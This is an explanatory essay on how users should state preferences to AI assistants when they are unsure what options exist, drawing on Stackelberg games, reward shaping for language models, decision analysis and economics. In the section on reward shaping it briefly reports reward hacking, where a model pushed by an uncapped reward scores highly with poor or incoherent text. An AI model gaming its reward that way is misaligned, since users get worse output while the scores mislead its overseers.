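To see why there are no others, suppose she could have obtained a better email that she knew about. The statement that gets this email from the full set would also get it from her shorter list, which contains fewer alternatives. She would have considered that statement, so the email she expected must be at least as good. She therefore got a worse one only because the assistant chose an email she didn't know about instead of the one she expected.

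Unawareness is therefore harmless if no unknown email scores higher than the expected one under her statement, and no statement would get her an unknown email that she prefers. Suppose the assistant can write the original two emails and a dull one that scores 0.3 on both qualities, with no penalty. If she claims a humour weight of 0.9, the assistant scores the dull email at about 0.40 and the funny one at 0.70. The dull email is also worth only 0.42 to her, so she loses nothing by being unaware of it.

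She also loses nothing by being unaware of an excellent email that she cannot obtain. The witty email is close to being unobtainable. If the designer raised its penalty from 0.35 to 0.37, no pair of weights would get it from the set of four. The professional email would beat it at humour weights below about 0.721, and the middling email would beat it above that. The best email a user with a weight of 0.79 could then get is the middling one. She would lose nothing by claiming 0.81 and about 0.145 by claiming 0.9. She would still like to have the witty email, but she would miss out on it because of the penalty, not her ignorance.

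Removing all the penalties would help, but only if she states her weights carefully. If she states her true weights, the assistant returns the witty email whether or not she has heard of it. However, she considers only two emails and thinks any weight above 0.707 will get the funny one, so she sees no reason to be exact. Any stated weight above 0.894 does get the funny email, so if she rounds up to 0.95, she loses 0.218. Even when the assistant has no leanings of its own, an unaware user can lose by describing her wishes loosely, because she doesn't know which details matter.

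### A language model held close to its usual behaviour

The email assistant always returns the option with the highest score. A language model instead assigns a probability to each possible response. Developers who steer a model towards what users like usually also keep it close to the base model they started from, so that it still writes fluently. Responses that the base model rarely produces are therefore hard to obtain, even though no designer chose to penalise them.

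Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, model this as a Stackelberg game. The leader supplies a reward model, which gives each response a score. She knows how much each response is really worth to the user, but she may supply different scores. The language model follows by choosing the probabilities that maximise

average reward − β × (divergence from the base model).

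The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and β sets how strongly it counts. The solution has a simple form. The model gives each response a probability proportional to

(its base probability) × exp(reward / β).

Taking the natural logarithm of this expression shows how it relates to the email model. A response with base probability q competes as though its reward were lower by −β ln q, which corresponds to the penalty γ. With β = 1, this quantity is about 0.11 for a response that the base model produces 90% of the time and about 2.30 for one that it produces 10% of the time.

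Wang and colleagues use these probabilities in an example about political neutrality. The base model answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning response at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the leader supplies these true values as rewards, the probability of a neutral response rises from 10% to only 23%, and the user's average utility is 1.23. If she supplies 0 and 3 instead, the probability rises to 69% and the average utility to 1.69.

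As in the email example, the leader does better by exaggerating. But adding back the penalties no longer gives the best result. It would produce a neutral response about 73% of the time and the worse response the other 27%, for an average utility of 1.73. Exaggerating more would raise that average, so something other than the user's utility has to limit the exaggeration.

Rewards are limited because the reward model is only an approximation. If its scores influence the language model too strongly, the language model can earn high rewards with poor or incoherent text, which researchers call reward hacking. Wang and colleagues observed this with Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. As they increased the influence of an uncapped reward, the scores kept rising, but the share of responses that another language model, GPT-4, judged at least as good as the base model's fell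 below 40%. This didn't happen when they capped the rewards tightly. Their theory therefore requires every reward to lie between 0 and a cap, B.

They prove that the best rewards under such a cap give B to every response whose true utility is above a threshold and 0 to every response below it. The threshold equals the user's average utility under those rewards. Slightly increasing the reward for one response makes that response more likely and all the others proportionally less likely. This raises the user's average utility if the response is better than the current average and lowers it if the response is worse. The leader therefore raises the reward for every above-average response to the cap and lowers the reward for every below-average one to zero.

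The average, and therefore the threshold, depends on which responses the model tends to produce, so the leader can't decide how to score a response by looking at that response alone. In the email model, by contrast, adding back known penalties worked for every feasible set. Under a cap, adding a new response to the set can change the best rewards, even if the leader can choose any score for every response.

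#### A leader who has missed a response

Wang and colleagues don't study unawareness, but a small example, different in kind from theirs, shows how it would matter. Suppose a model can give three responses, worth 1, 2 and 3 to the user, with base probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The cap is 3 and β is 1. The table gives the user's average utility under different rewards.

| Rewards for the responses worth 1, 2 and 3 | Average utility |
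|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 (base model) | 1.60 |
| 1, 2, 3 (the truth) | 2.33 |
| 0, 0, 3 (best under the cap) | 2.71 |
| 0, 3, 3 | 2.40 |
| 0, 3, 0 | 1.92 |

A leader who knows about all three responses rewards only the best one. The resulting average is 2.71, so the response worth 2 falls below the threshold. Now suppose she is unaware of the response worth 3. She thinks she is choosing between responses worth 1 and 2, and calculates that rewarding only the better one will give an average of about 1.87, which becomes her threshold.

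An unaware user loses much less if the rewards she states extend sensibly to responses she has not considered. If she states a general rule, such as "give 3 to anything worth more than 1.87", the response she missed also gets the full reward. Her average utility is then 2.40, a loss of 0.31, which is still slightly better than honest rewards would have achieved. If she instead lists approved responses and gives 0 to everything else, her average falls to 1.92, a loss of 0.79, which is well below the result of honest rewards.

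Both results also exceed the 1.87 she expected. Like the email user who claimed 0.81, she does better than she predicted but misses an even better result.

The loss depends on how common the missed response is. Suppose the base probabilities are 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01, so the best response is rare. Rewarding it alone would now give an average of only 1.66, because even the full reward can't make it common. The leader should instead reward both the responses worth 2 and 3, which gives 1.95. A leader who is unaware of the rare response and supplies a general rule does this, so she loses nothing. If she supplies a list that leaves out the rare response, she loses only about 0.02.

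Wang and colleagues give a related example with an informed leader and five possible responses. Rewarding only the user's favourite response, which the base model rarely produces, gives an average of 1.06. Their method also raises the rewards of other good responses that the base model produces more often, which gives an average of 1.39.

#### Estimating the threshold from samples

In practice, a leader can't list everything a language model might write, so Wang and colleagues estimate the threshold by drawing sample responses from the base model, scoring them and finding the threshold that fits them. Their main experiments used 10 samples or candidates per prompt. They also replaced the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, so a small change in a response's score couldn't flip its reward from 0 to B.

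They tested the method on two language models of about 8 billion parameters each, using two public sets of prompts. It achieved the highest average reward in every setting, although the gains were often modest. In one setting, the average rose from 3.23 with unshaped rewards to 3.33. They used the same reward model to steer the responses and to score them, which could inflate the method's scores. When they scored the responses with a different reward model, the method still did better, but in one of the three comparisons the difference was only 0.06.

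These experiments support the idea that true preferences aren't always the best ones to state, but they are a weaker test of the threshold theorem. The estimate gives extra weight to responses above the threshold, and the researchers limited that weight to 2 to keep the calculation stable. Where the weight in the theorem is larger than 2, their threshold is lower than the optimal one, so the method rewards some responses that fall below the optimal threshold.

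Sampling also lets the leader discover responses she would not have thought of, but a small sample can miss some. With 10 independent samples, a response that the base model gives 20% of the time has about an 11% chance of not appearing. One that it gives 1% of the time has about a 90% chance of not appearing, but missing it usually matters less because it has little effect on the threshold. In one setting, doubling the number of candidates to 20 raised the average reward from 3.33 to 3.40 and nearly doubled the time per response, from about 30 seconds to 56. Wang and colleagues decided that the gain wasn't worth the extra time and kept to 10.

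## When the user has only a prior over the option set

The users in the last section were sure which emails the assistant could write, and they were wrong. Many people are less sure. Someone who has heard that the assistant can write an email that is both witty and professional, but has never seen it do so, might think there is a 60% chance that it can.

In the general version of the model in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, the feasible set is drawn at random from a prior that the user knows, and she makes her statement before learning which set was drawn. The paper ends its email example by claiming that she has the same problem as the unaware user, because her statement will be wrong for some of the possible sets, but it doesn't work this out. The calculations below are not in the paper, but they use its four emails, their penalties and the user whose true humour weight is 0.79.

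### One statement for two possible sets

Let q be the probability that the assistant can write only the funny email and the professional one. With probability 1 − q, it can also write the middling and witty emails. The user knows each email's value to her and its penalty, so she can work out what each statement would get her from either set.

| Stated humour weight | Value if two emails exist | Value if all four exist | Loss if two exist | Loss if all four exist |
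|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 0.613 | 0.613 | 0.177 | 0.395 |
| 0.70 to 0.742 | 0.613 | 1.008 | 0.177 | 0 |
| 0.742 to 0.80 | 0.613 | 0.935 | 0.177 | 0.073 |
| 0.80 to 0.862 | 0.790 | 0.935 | 0 | 0.073 |
| Above 0.862 | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0 | 0.218 |

She can rule out three of these ranges without knowing q. Whichever set exists, a weight of 0.71 is at least as good as anything below 0.70 or between 0.742 and 0.80, and 0.81 is at least as good as anything above 0.862. Her true weight, 0.79, is in one of the ranges she rules out, so stating it is never her best choice if she is at all unsure about the set.

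That leaves 0.71 and 0.81. Their expected values are:

- 0.613q + 1.008(1 − q) if she states 0.71
- 0.790q + 0.935(1 − q) if she states 0.81

The two are equal when 0.177q = 0.073(1 − q), which gives q ≈ 0.29. Below that she should state 0.71, and above it she should state 0.81 or anything else up to 0.862.

A user who thinks there is a 60% chance that the witty email exists should still state 0.81, even though that can't get her the witty email. If she states 0.81 and all four emails exist, she gets the middling one and loses only 0.073. If she states 0.71 and only two exist, she gets the professional one and loses 0.177. She should state 0.71 only if she is at least about 71% confident that the witty email exists.

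The switching point depends on the user's tastes. It is about 0.52 for a user whose true humour weight is 0.75, and about 0.10 for one whose weight is 0.85. The more a user cares about humour, the more she loses if she gets the professional email, and the less she gains from getting the witty email instead of the middling one.

Game theorists call this kind of problem a Bayesian Stackelberg game. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi et al., 2026) explains that it adds one step to an ordinary Stackelberg game: after the leader commits, chance draws the follower's type, which determines how the follower responds. Here, the assistant is the follower, and its type is its feasible set.

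### Bad luck and mistakes

Suppose the user thinks q is 0.1, states 0.71 and gets the professional email. With hindsight she would have stated 0.81, and she has lost 0.177. But if 0.1 was a reasonable estimate, she made no mistake, because she took a 10% risk of losing 0.177 to avoid a 90% risk of losing 0.073.

By contrast, the user who was certain that only two emails existed made a statement that was best only according to a false belief. A user with a prior can make a similar mistake if her probabilities are badly off. Suppose she writes many emails, and the topic determines whether the assistant can blend humour with professionalism. If it can't do so for half of them, but she believes that q is 0.1, she will keep stating 0.71 and get 0.811 on average, when stating 0.81 would get her 0.863. Her good and bad luck will roughly cancel out over many emails, but she will keep losing about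 0.05 per email on average until she corrects her estimate.

In another example from *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, a user has to choose between two styles of email. The right style gives her a payoff of 5 and the wrong one a payoff of −10. She can work out the right style by thinking hard, which lowers her payoff by 4, or ask an assistant that is right 90% of the time, which lowers it by 1. Thinking leaves her with 5 − 4 = 1. Asking leaves her with 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 2.5 on average, so she asks and accepts a known 10% risk of choosing the wrong style.

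### What it is worth to find out

If the user could learn which set exists before making her statement, she would lose nothing. Learning the set is therefore worth as much to her as the loss she would otherwise expect:

- 0.177q if q is below 0.29, because she would have stated 0.71
- 0.073(1 − q) if q is above 0.29, because she would have stated 0.81

The value of the information is zero when she is certain either way and about 0.036 when q is 0.5. It peaks at the switching point at about 0.05, which is only about 5% of what the witty email is worth to her.

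Whether that is enough depends on how much effort it takes to find out. The model in *Generative AI as Economic Agents* subtracts a penalty for exchanging messages from the user's payoff. This penalty can represent the time she takes to write a request and read the reply. If the penalty for finding out is 0.02, doing so is worthwhile when q is between about 0.11 and 0.72, but if the penalty is 0.06, it is never worthwhile.

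A trial draft is more worthwhile than this suggests, because she can keep the draft if it is good and needs a second request only if her first stated weight turns out to be wrong. Suppose she states a weight of 0.81. If she gets the funny email, she knows that only two emails exist and that she already has the better one. If she gets the middling email, she knows that all four exist and can ask again with a weight of 0.71.

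The chance to ask again also changes what she should say first. If a second request reduces her utility by less than 0.073, she will make one whenever the first goes wrong, so she ends up with the best available email in either case. Her first request should therefore make a second as unlikely as possible, which means starting with 0.71 if q is below 0.5 and with 0.81 if it is above. The user who thought the witty email 60% likely should now try for it first.

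Assistants can make a similar calculation when they are unsure what a user wants. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model compare the expected gain from asking the user a question with the user's effort in answering it. In tests on 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this method consistently matched or beat the best hand-tuned baselines. In the email example, the user is instead uncertain about the assistant's options, but the same comparison could presumably help an assistant decide when to mention an option the user may not expect.

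### When some loss is unavoidable

The two-set example is an instance of a general rule. If one statement is best for every option set the user thinks possible, she can make it and lose nothing. Otherwise, she can't avoid an expected loss.

The user's expected loss is the sum, over the possible sets, of each set's probability times her loss if that set exists. No loss can be negative, so the sum is zero only if her loss is zero for every set with positive probability, which means her statement must be best for each of those sets. The size of those positive probabilities affects her expected loss, but not whether it can be zero.

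For the user with a weight of 0.79, the best statements are those above 0.80 if two emails exist and those between 0.70 and 0.742 if all four do. These ranges don't overlap, so whatever she states, she will get a worse email than she could have in at least one case. Only users with true weights between about 0.707 and 0.894 have this problem. Someone with a true weight of 0.6 prefers the professional email to the funny one and likes the witty email best. If she states 0.71, she gets the professional email from the smaller set and the witty email from the larger one, so she doesn't need to know which set exists. Someone with a true weight of 0.95 likes the funny email best in either case and can get it by stating her true weight.

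The rule also depends on what a user can say. The email user has to gamble because she can't raise both weights at once. If she could double them, to 1.58 and 1.226, the same statement would get her the best email from either set, because doubling the weights makes the penalties matter less. If only two emails exist, the funny one would score 1.38 and the professional one 1.226. If all four exist, the witty one would score 1.67 and the middling one, in second place, 1.62.

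When no statement works for every set, the best compromise can be hard to find. The calculation is easy with two sets and one weight, but there may be thousands of possible sets. According to *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025), computing the leader's best commitment in a Bayesian Stackelberg game is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can solve every such problem in a reasonable time. *Generalized Principal-Agency* (2022) proves that it is hard even to find a commitment that is guaranteed to come close to the best. That paper also considers a leader who first asks the follower for its type and prepares a separate commitment for each answer, much as a user might ask what the assistant can write before saying what she wants. Computing those commitments is just as hard in general, but a more flexible version, which the paper calls a mixed policy, can be computed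 in a reasonable time. These results describe the worst cases, and many everyday requests are probably much easier.

### Without a reliable prior

A user may be able to list the possible sets but have no good basis for a probability such as 60%. She could then choose the statement whose largest possible loss is smallest. Stating 0.71 could lead to a loss as large as 0.177, while the loss from stating 0.81 is at most 0.073, so she should state 0.81.

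She can get a better guarantee by choosing at random. If she states 0.71 with probability 0.29 and 0.81 otherwise, her expected loss is about 0.05 whichever set exists. This equals the peak value of learning the set, because randomising this way limits her expected loss to what it would be under the worst prior, 0.29. The guarantee applies only to her average loss. She could still lose 0.177 on any single email, so someone who writes one important email may prefer to state 0.81.

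*Delegation without Priors* (2026) finds that randomising also helps in a more traditional delegation problem. A principal lets an agent choose an action because only the agent knows the circumstances, but he always wants a somewhat higher action than she does. She has no reliable prior over the circumstances and wants to keep her largest regret as small as possible. Her best rule is to pick at random the set of actions he may choose from. Unlike the email user, she knows which actions exist, and her uncertainty is about the circumstances.

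### How a prior differs from unawareness

A user who gives the larger set even a small probability has a reason, which an unaware user lacks, to state 0.81 rather than 0.9. If she knew that only two emails existed, she would be indifferent between stating 0.81 and stating 0.9. Suppose she instead gives the larger set a probability of 1%. Stating 0.81 now gives her a 1% chance of the middling email, which is worth 0.145 more to her than the funny one. The expected gain is only about 0.0015, but she loses nothing by stating 0.81 if there are only two emails.

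The contrast is sharper for the user with a true weight of 0.6, who lost 0.3 by telling the truth when she was unaware of the blended emails. If she thinks there is even a 1% chance that they exist, she should state 0.71. This still gets her the professional email if only two emails exist, and the witty one if all four do.

If a user with a prior can give each email its own value, she can do so for every email in every set she considers possible. If she also knows the penalties, she can add them back to her true values, stating 0.99 for the funny email, 0.613 for the professional one, 1.185 for the middling one and 1.358 for the witty one. The assistant then ranks the emails as she does, whichever set exists, so her prior no longer matters. An unaware user can do this only for the emails she knows about, which can leave her worse off than telling the truth, as the previous section showed.

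Deng and Li (2026) make the same distinction about contracts in *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts*. They note that in most earlier work, the principal knows that she is uncertain about what the agent can do and designs the contract to protect herself. In their model, the principal doesn't know that her list of the agent's actions is incomplete, so she writes the contract that would be best if the list were complete.

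A user who can't list the possible sets also learns less from trial drafts. The user with a prior needed only one draft to find out which set existed, because she already knew what each set contained. Bollini and colleagues study a leader who plays repeatedly without knowing what types of follower there might be. If she sees only what the follower does, then for any learning method there are games in which her total loss grows exponentially with the number of bits needed to write down the follower's payoffs. With 32-bit numbers, her loss is on the order of 2⁶⁴. In these games, she gains only if her commitment falls in one small region, and every commitment outside it produces the same feedback. If she also sees the follower's type after each round, their algorithm brings her average loss per round towards zero.

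This is again a worst case, and the search is much easier in the email example. The witty email appears for stated weights between 0.70 and 0.742, so a user who tried weights 0.04 apart would find it within about 25 drafts. Few people would try that many, but the search is possible. Learning the follower's type corresponds to seeing the assistant's full list of options after each request, which would end the search at once.

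An unaware user who discovers a new email, like the one who stated 0.81 and got the middling email, still has to form a prior about what else might exist. Reverse Bayesianism, the rule that keeps the relative likelihoods of old possibilities the same, doesn't help her much. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* applies it only to possibilities that the person can't yet rule out, and *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) likewise treats it as the special case in which a discovery rules nothing out. The only possibility she had considered was that just two emails existed, and the new email rules that out. She has no relative likelihoods left to preserve, so she has to judge afresh how likely the witty email is, if it occurs to her at all.

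### Whether to delegate at all

So far, the user has decided to use the assistant. If she doesn't know what it can produce, she may also wonder whether to use it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) sets out a framework for this decision based on how accurate an agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its reach, meaning the acts available to it. An assistant's reach corresponds to X.

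Herrmann and colleagues first consider a principal who would delegate any decision at all to an agent. If the two share the same values, she should do so only if she totally trusts the agent's beliefs. This means that whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, she comes to expect that too. This result comes from earlier work by Dorst and co-authors.

They then prove a stricter condition for agents whose values may differ from hers. Suppose she learned exactly what the agent believes and values. Whenever she would then strictly prefer one act to another, the agent must strictly prefer it as well. The proof assumes that:

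- both of them maximise expected utility
- the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values
- an agent that is indifferent between two acts might choose either
- any two acts can be combined into one that follows the first if some event happens and the second if it doesn't
- two outcomes exist that she doesn't value equally, and some act guarantees each of them

The assumption about combining acts is strong because it implies that any disagreement between the user and the assistant, however small or unlikely, will affect some decision she would have to delegate.

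When the range of possible decisions is narrower, the principal can delegate despite some disagreement. In one of their examples, she thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and will be offered a bet that pays her 1 − x if it rains and costs her x if it doesn't. She doesn't know x yet. The agent will think the chance of rain is either 60% or 40%, and she believes it is so underconfident that 60% means rain is certain and 40% means rain is impossible. She can safely let it decide, whatever x is. If x is 0.5, for example, she expects to break even by betting herself, but the agent will bet only when it is going to rain. They would still disagree about some bets. If x is 0.9 and the agent's estimate is 60%, it will turn down a bet that she would want to take.

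Reach matters because an agent that can do more will also face different decisions. A principal therefore has to compare how well she would do with her own decisions and how well the agent would do with its own. Herrmann and colleagues do this for simple gambles that a person can accept or turn down. They give each party a score, where lower is better, by adding the expected losses from gambles wrongly accepted to the winnings missed by turning gambles down, then subtracting the winnings from gambles rightly accepted.

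In the paper's example, two people, Alice and Bob, have identical beliefs and values, which isolates the effect of reach. Each opens a box if its average payoff isn't negative. Alice is equally likely to face any of three boxes, whose average payoffs are 2, 0 and −1.67. Bob is equally likely to face any of those three or two others, whose average payoffs are 2.5 and 5. Alice scores −0.11 and Bob scores −1.57, and his lower score means she should delegate to him. She could delegate even if their interests differed a little. Her winnings average about 0.67 per box and his average 1.9, so she would still come out ahead if he charged her 1 for each box.

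The score and the average winnings agree here, but not always. The score equals minus the average winnings plus the winnings missed by turning gambles down. It therefore penalizes an agent for meeting risky gambles and sensibly refusing them. Suppose Alice always faces a box that pays 1. Bob is equally likely to face a box that pays 3 or a box that he leaves shut because it has even odds of paying 8 or costing 10. He wins 1.5 on average and she wins 1, yet his score is 0.5 and hers is −1, so under the rule she should not delegate. If she cares only about what she ends up with, she should compare average winnings when she and Bob face different decisions.

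More reach can also make delegation worse if it gives the agent access to much worse options. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could learn by delegating repeatedly and tracking the results, but they warn that trial and error is less suitable when the stakes are high.

What the email user should state depends on whether she can reject the assistant's draft. Suppose she can, and that an email she wrote herself would be worth 0.85 to her after allowing for the effort. If only two emails exist, the assistant can't beat that, so she will write her own whatever she stated. Her statement matters only if all four exist, so she should state 0.71 even if she thinks it unlikely that they do. Asking the assistant first gains her 0.158(1 − q) on average, so she should ask whenever making the request loses her less than that.

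The model in *Generative AI as Economic Agents* covers assistants that act directly, as long as the user keeps her veto. If the assistant sends the email without showing it to her, she can no longer send her own instead. Her best statement is still 0.71 or 0.81, depending on q, but ignoring the cost of the request, she should delegate only if q is below about 0.59.

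## Preferences stated as weights or prices

In the email examples so far, each extra point of humour was worth the same to the user, however funny the email already was. An assistant without penalties would therefore have served her perfectly if she had stated her true weights. But preferences are often curved. A user who asks for a funny and professional email may value extra humour a lot in a stiff email and very little in one that is already all jokes. If she can state only a pair of weights, the best pair depends on what the assistant can write, even if the assistant has no penalties.

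Suppose an email is worth its humour score multiplied by its professionalism score. An email that scores 0.5 on both is worth 0.25 to her, and one that scores 0.9 and 0.1 is worth only 0.09. The assistant adds up the two scores, using the weights she states, and returns the email with the highest total. Now compare two assistants:

- The first can write any email whose squared scores add up to at most 1. Its best email for her scores about 0.71 on both qualities and is worth 0.5.
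- The second can reach only half as much professionalism at each level of humour. Its best email for her scores about 0.71 for humour and 0.35 for professionalism, and is worth 0.25.

The table shows what she gets if she gives professionalism a weight of 1 and varies the weight on humour.

| Weight on humour | Value from the first assistant | Value from the second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.200 |
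| 0.8 | 0.488 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.250 |

She should weight the two qualities equally with the first assistant and give humour half as much weight as the other quality with the second. If she thinks she is equally likely to be using either assistant, giving humour about 0.8 times the weight of the other quality is close to the best compromise.

The right weights are her marginal values at the best available email, meaning how much one more point of each quality would be worth to her there. With this utility function, an extra point of humour is worth the email's professionalism score, and an extra point of professionalism is worth its humour score. At the second assistant's best email, those marginal values are 0.35 for humour and 0.71 for professionalism, a ratio of one to two. If she states weights in that ratio, no email the second assistant can write has a higher weighted total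 than this one. But to work out those weights, she has to know roughly which email she will end up with.

Sometimes no weights work, even if she knows every option. Suppose the assistant can write only three emails, scoring (1, 0.1), (0.1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The balanced email is worth 0.25 to her and the others 0.1 each. But the two lopsided emails average 0.55 on each quality, so whatever positive weights she states, at least one of them beats the balanced email. If she could instead tell the assistant to multiply the scores, she would get her favourite email from any of these sets without knowing what was in them.

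### Weights and the range of options

Even when preferences aren't curved, weights can mislead if the scales behind them change with the options. Decision analysts, who help people compare options with several attributes, often score each attribute from 0 for the worst option available to 10 for the best. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, calls this a local scale. On such a scale, televisions that cost $5,050, $5,075 and $5,200 score 10, 8.3 and 0 for price. Adding a $6,000 television would change those scores to 10, 9.7 and 8.4.

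Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) write in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* that the greater an attribute's range, the greater its weight has to be. If the range of prices doubles, each point on the price scale stands for twice as many dollars, so the weight on price should double relative to the other weights. Without knowing the range, an assistant can't tell from a weight of 0.7 on price how much the buyer would pay for anything.

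Monat gives an example in which a buyer choosing between three cars puts a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.1 each on fuel economy, performance and style. The Cavalier costs $15,900, the Saturn $16,000 and the Accord $16,100. The Cavalier is no better than the others on any attribute except price, but on local scales it wins with a total of 7.0, against 4.1 for the Saturn and 3.0 for the Accord. (The paper prints the Accord's total as 0.3, but its own figures give 3.0.) The Accord gets 26 miles per gallon and the Cavalier 22, and the buyer's weights imply that this difference is worth a seventh of the $200 price range, or about $29. If the prices had spanned $14,000, the same weights would have implied that the difference was worth $2,000.

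Monat calculates that fully correcting for the ranges would cut the weight on price from 0.7 to about 0.18. The Accord would then score 8.2, far ahead of the other two.

People tend not to make the whole correction. In one experiment that Monat reviews, college students judged other students' performance from their midterm and final exam grades. The researchers varied the range of scores that they reported, but the weights the students gave to the two exams didn't change. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, ran two experiments that compared three ways of asking for weights. Monat reports the results on an index that equals 1 if people adjust their weights fully to the range and 0 if they don't adjust them at all:

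- When people directly rated how important each attribute was, the index was 0.12.
- When they compared the importance of moving from the worst to the best level of each attribute, known as swing weighting, it was 0.62.
- When they traded one attribute off against another, it was between 0.63 and 0.78.

Even an index of 0.62 may not be enough, because with the weights Monat gives for a car buyer at that level of sensitivity, the Cavalier still beats the Accord by 5.07 to 4.94. Von Nitzsch and Weber's subjects adjusted less, with an average index of 0.34 in Monat's table. In a study of apartment choices, however, people did change their weights when the range of rents changed.

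One explanation, which Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) suggested in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, is that their subjects had plausible ranges in mind when they judged importance and saw no reason to change their weights when the list of alternatives changed. That seems a sensible way to talk about importance in general, but it would cause trouble with an assistant that scored options on a local scale, because the user would choose her weights for the range she imagined and the assistant would apply them to the range it found.

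Monat's remedy is to fix the scale in advance. If the buyer decides that $4,000 scores 10 and $6,000 scores 0, the three televisions score 4.75, about 4.6 and 4, whatever else is on the list. Fischer preferred local scales, partly because options that differ only slightly can look identical on a wide one. A user could also avoid scales by stating how much she must gain on one objective to make up for a given loss on another, which Keeney (2002) calls a value trade-off in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*. For example, "I would pay $200 for each extra mile per gallon" means the same thing whichever cars the assistant finds.

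These remedies keep the meaning of the statement fixed, but it still won't be right everywhere if the value she places on each extra unit changes across the range. A driver might pay $200 to go from 22 miles per gallon to 23 but only $50 to go from 50 to 51. A single figure can then match her preferences in only one part of the range, and she still has to guess which part the assistant will choose from.

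### Prices and orders

Economists have studied this guess in another setting. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman considers a planner who wants a producer to make some amount q of a good, such as clean air. The planner knows the benefit B(q) but is unsure of the producer's cost, C(q, θ), because only the producer will learn the value of θ. She can announce a price p for each unit and let the producer choose how much to make, or she can order a fixed amount.

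This closely fits the model of delegated search. An option is an amount q and its production cost, and θ determines which pairs are in the feasible set, X. The planner's true preferences are B(q) minus the cost. The producer chooses the amount that maximises p × q minus the cost, so a planner who names a price p in effect states that every unit is worth p, however many there are. There is no penalty. The planner has a prior over θ, just as the email user had a prior over two possible sets.

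Suppose the benefit of q units is 10q − q²/2 and the cost is θq + q²/2, where θ is equally likely to be 2 or 6. An extra unit is worth 10 − q to the planner and costs θ + q to make. The best amount is therefore 4 units if θ is 2, for a net benefit of 16, and 2 units if θ is 6, for a net benefit of 4. At a price p, the producer makes p − θ units. The table gives the net benefit for several instructions.

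| Instruction | If θ is 2 | If θ is 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 6 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| Price of 7 | 15 | 3 | 9 |
| Price of 8 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Order for 3 units | 15 | 3 | 9 |

The right price, like the right weight, is the marginal value at the option finally chosen. That is 10 − 4 = 6 if θ is 2, and 10 − 2 = 8 if θ is 6. A planner who knows only the probabilities does best with a price of 7. She then gets 5 units instead of 4 when production is cheap, and 1 unit instead of 2 when it is expensive.

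A planner who is certain that θ is 2 names a price of 6. If she is wrong, the producer makes nothing and she gets 0, although she could have had 4. An order wouldn't have protected her, because the 4 units she would have ordered would also have left her with a net benefit of 0. She makes the same mistake as the email user who was sure that only two emails existed.

In this example, the best price and the best order are equally good. Weitzman's main result is a formula for the difference between them:

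Δ ≈ σ²B″ / (2C″²) + σ² / (2C″)

- Δ is the average net benefit from the best price minus the average net benefit from the best order.
- σ² is the variance of the marginal cost, which measures how unsure the planner is about costs. In the example, the marginal cost is 2 above or below its average, so σ² is 4.
- C″ is the slope of the marginal cost, or how quickly each further unit becomes more expensive. Here it is 1.
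- B″ is the slope of the marginal benefit, or how quickly further units lose value. It is negative, and here it is −1.

At a fixed price, the producer makes more when units are cheap and less when they are expensive. The first term is the harm from this variation, which is greater if the planner's benefits are sharply curved. The second term is the resulting saving on costs. In the example, the terms are −2 and +2, so they cancel out. The formula is exact when costs and benefits are quadratic and these slopes are fixed, as here. Otherwise, it is an approximation for small uncertainty about costs.

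Changing the curvature of the benefit breaks the tie. If the benefit is 10q − q²/4, the best order is 4 units and the best price is 8. The price yields an average net benefit of 13, and the order yields 12. If the benefit is 16q − q², the best order and price are the same, but the order yields 24 on average and the price 22. Prices do better than orders when benefits curve less than costs, and worse when benefits curve more.

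Weitzman's example of when orders work better than prices is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. If the planner set a price for flights, she could get too few, which would be a disaster, or far more than she needed. Prices are also risky when the marginal cost is nearly flat, because a small error in the price then changes output a great deal. Weights can cause the same problem for an email user. If an assistant can trade humour for professionalism at an almost constant rate, a slight change in her weights could move the result from one extreme to the other.

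She could instead give an order by specifying the email almost completely. But Weitzman's producer can make any amount at some cost, whereas an assistant may be unable to write the email she specified.

The planner's uncertainty about her own benefits doesn't appear in the formula, because it harms both methods equally. But it matters if costs tend to be high when the good is most valuable. A price then makes the producer cut back at the wrong time, which is a reason to use an order instead.

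### Stating the whole schedule

Instead of setting a price or placing an order, the planner can offer to pay the producer 10q − q²/2 in total for q units, which is her whole benefit schedule. The producer then maximises B(q) minus the cost, which is also what she wants to maximise. It makes 4 units if θ is 2 and 2 units if θ is 6, so the net benefit is 16 or 4, an average of 10. This is the u + γ statement with no penalty to add back, and she needs no prior over θ to make it. She could also subtract a fixed sum from every payment to keep some of the gain, as long as the producer still found it worthwhile to take part.

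Kaplow and Shavell (2002) make this argument in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*. They consider a polluting firm that knows its cost of cutting emissions and a state that doesn't. If the tax on each level of emissions equals the harm done at that level, the firm bears the full social cost of its choice and picks the best level. The state needs to know only the harm to set this tax. To find the best single tax rate or the best limit on emissions, it must also know how likely different costs are, even though each is just one number.

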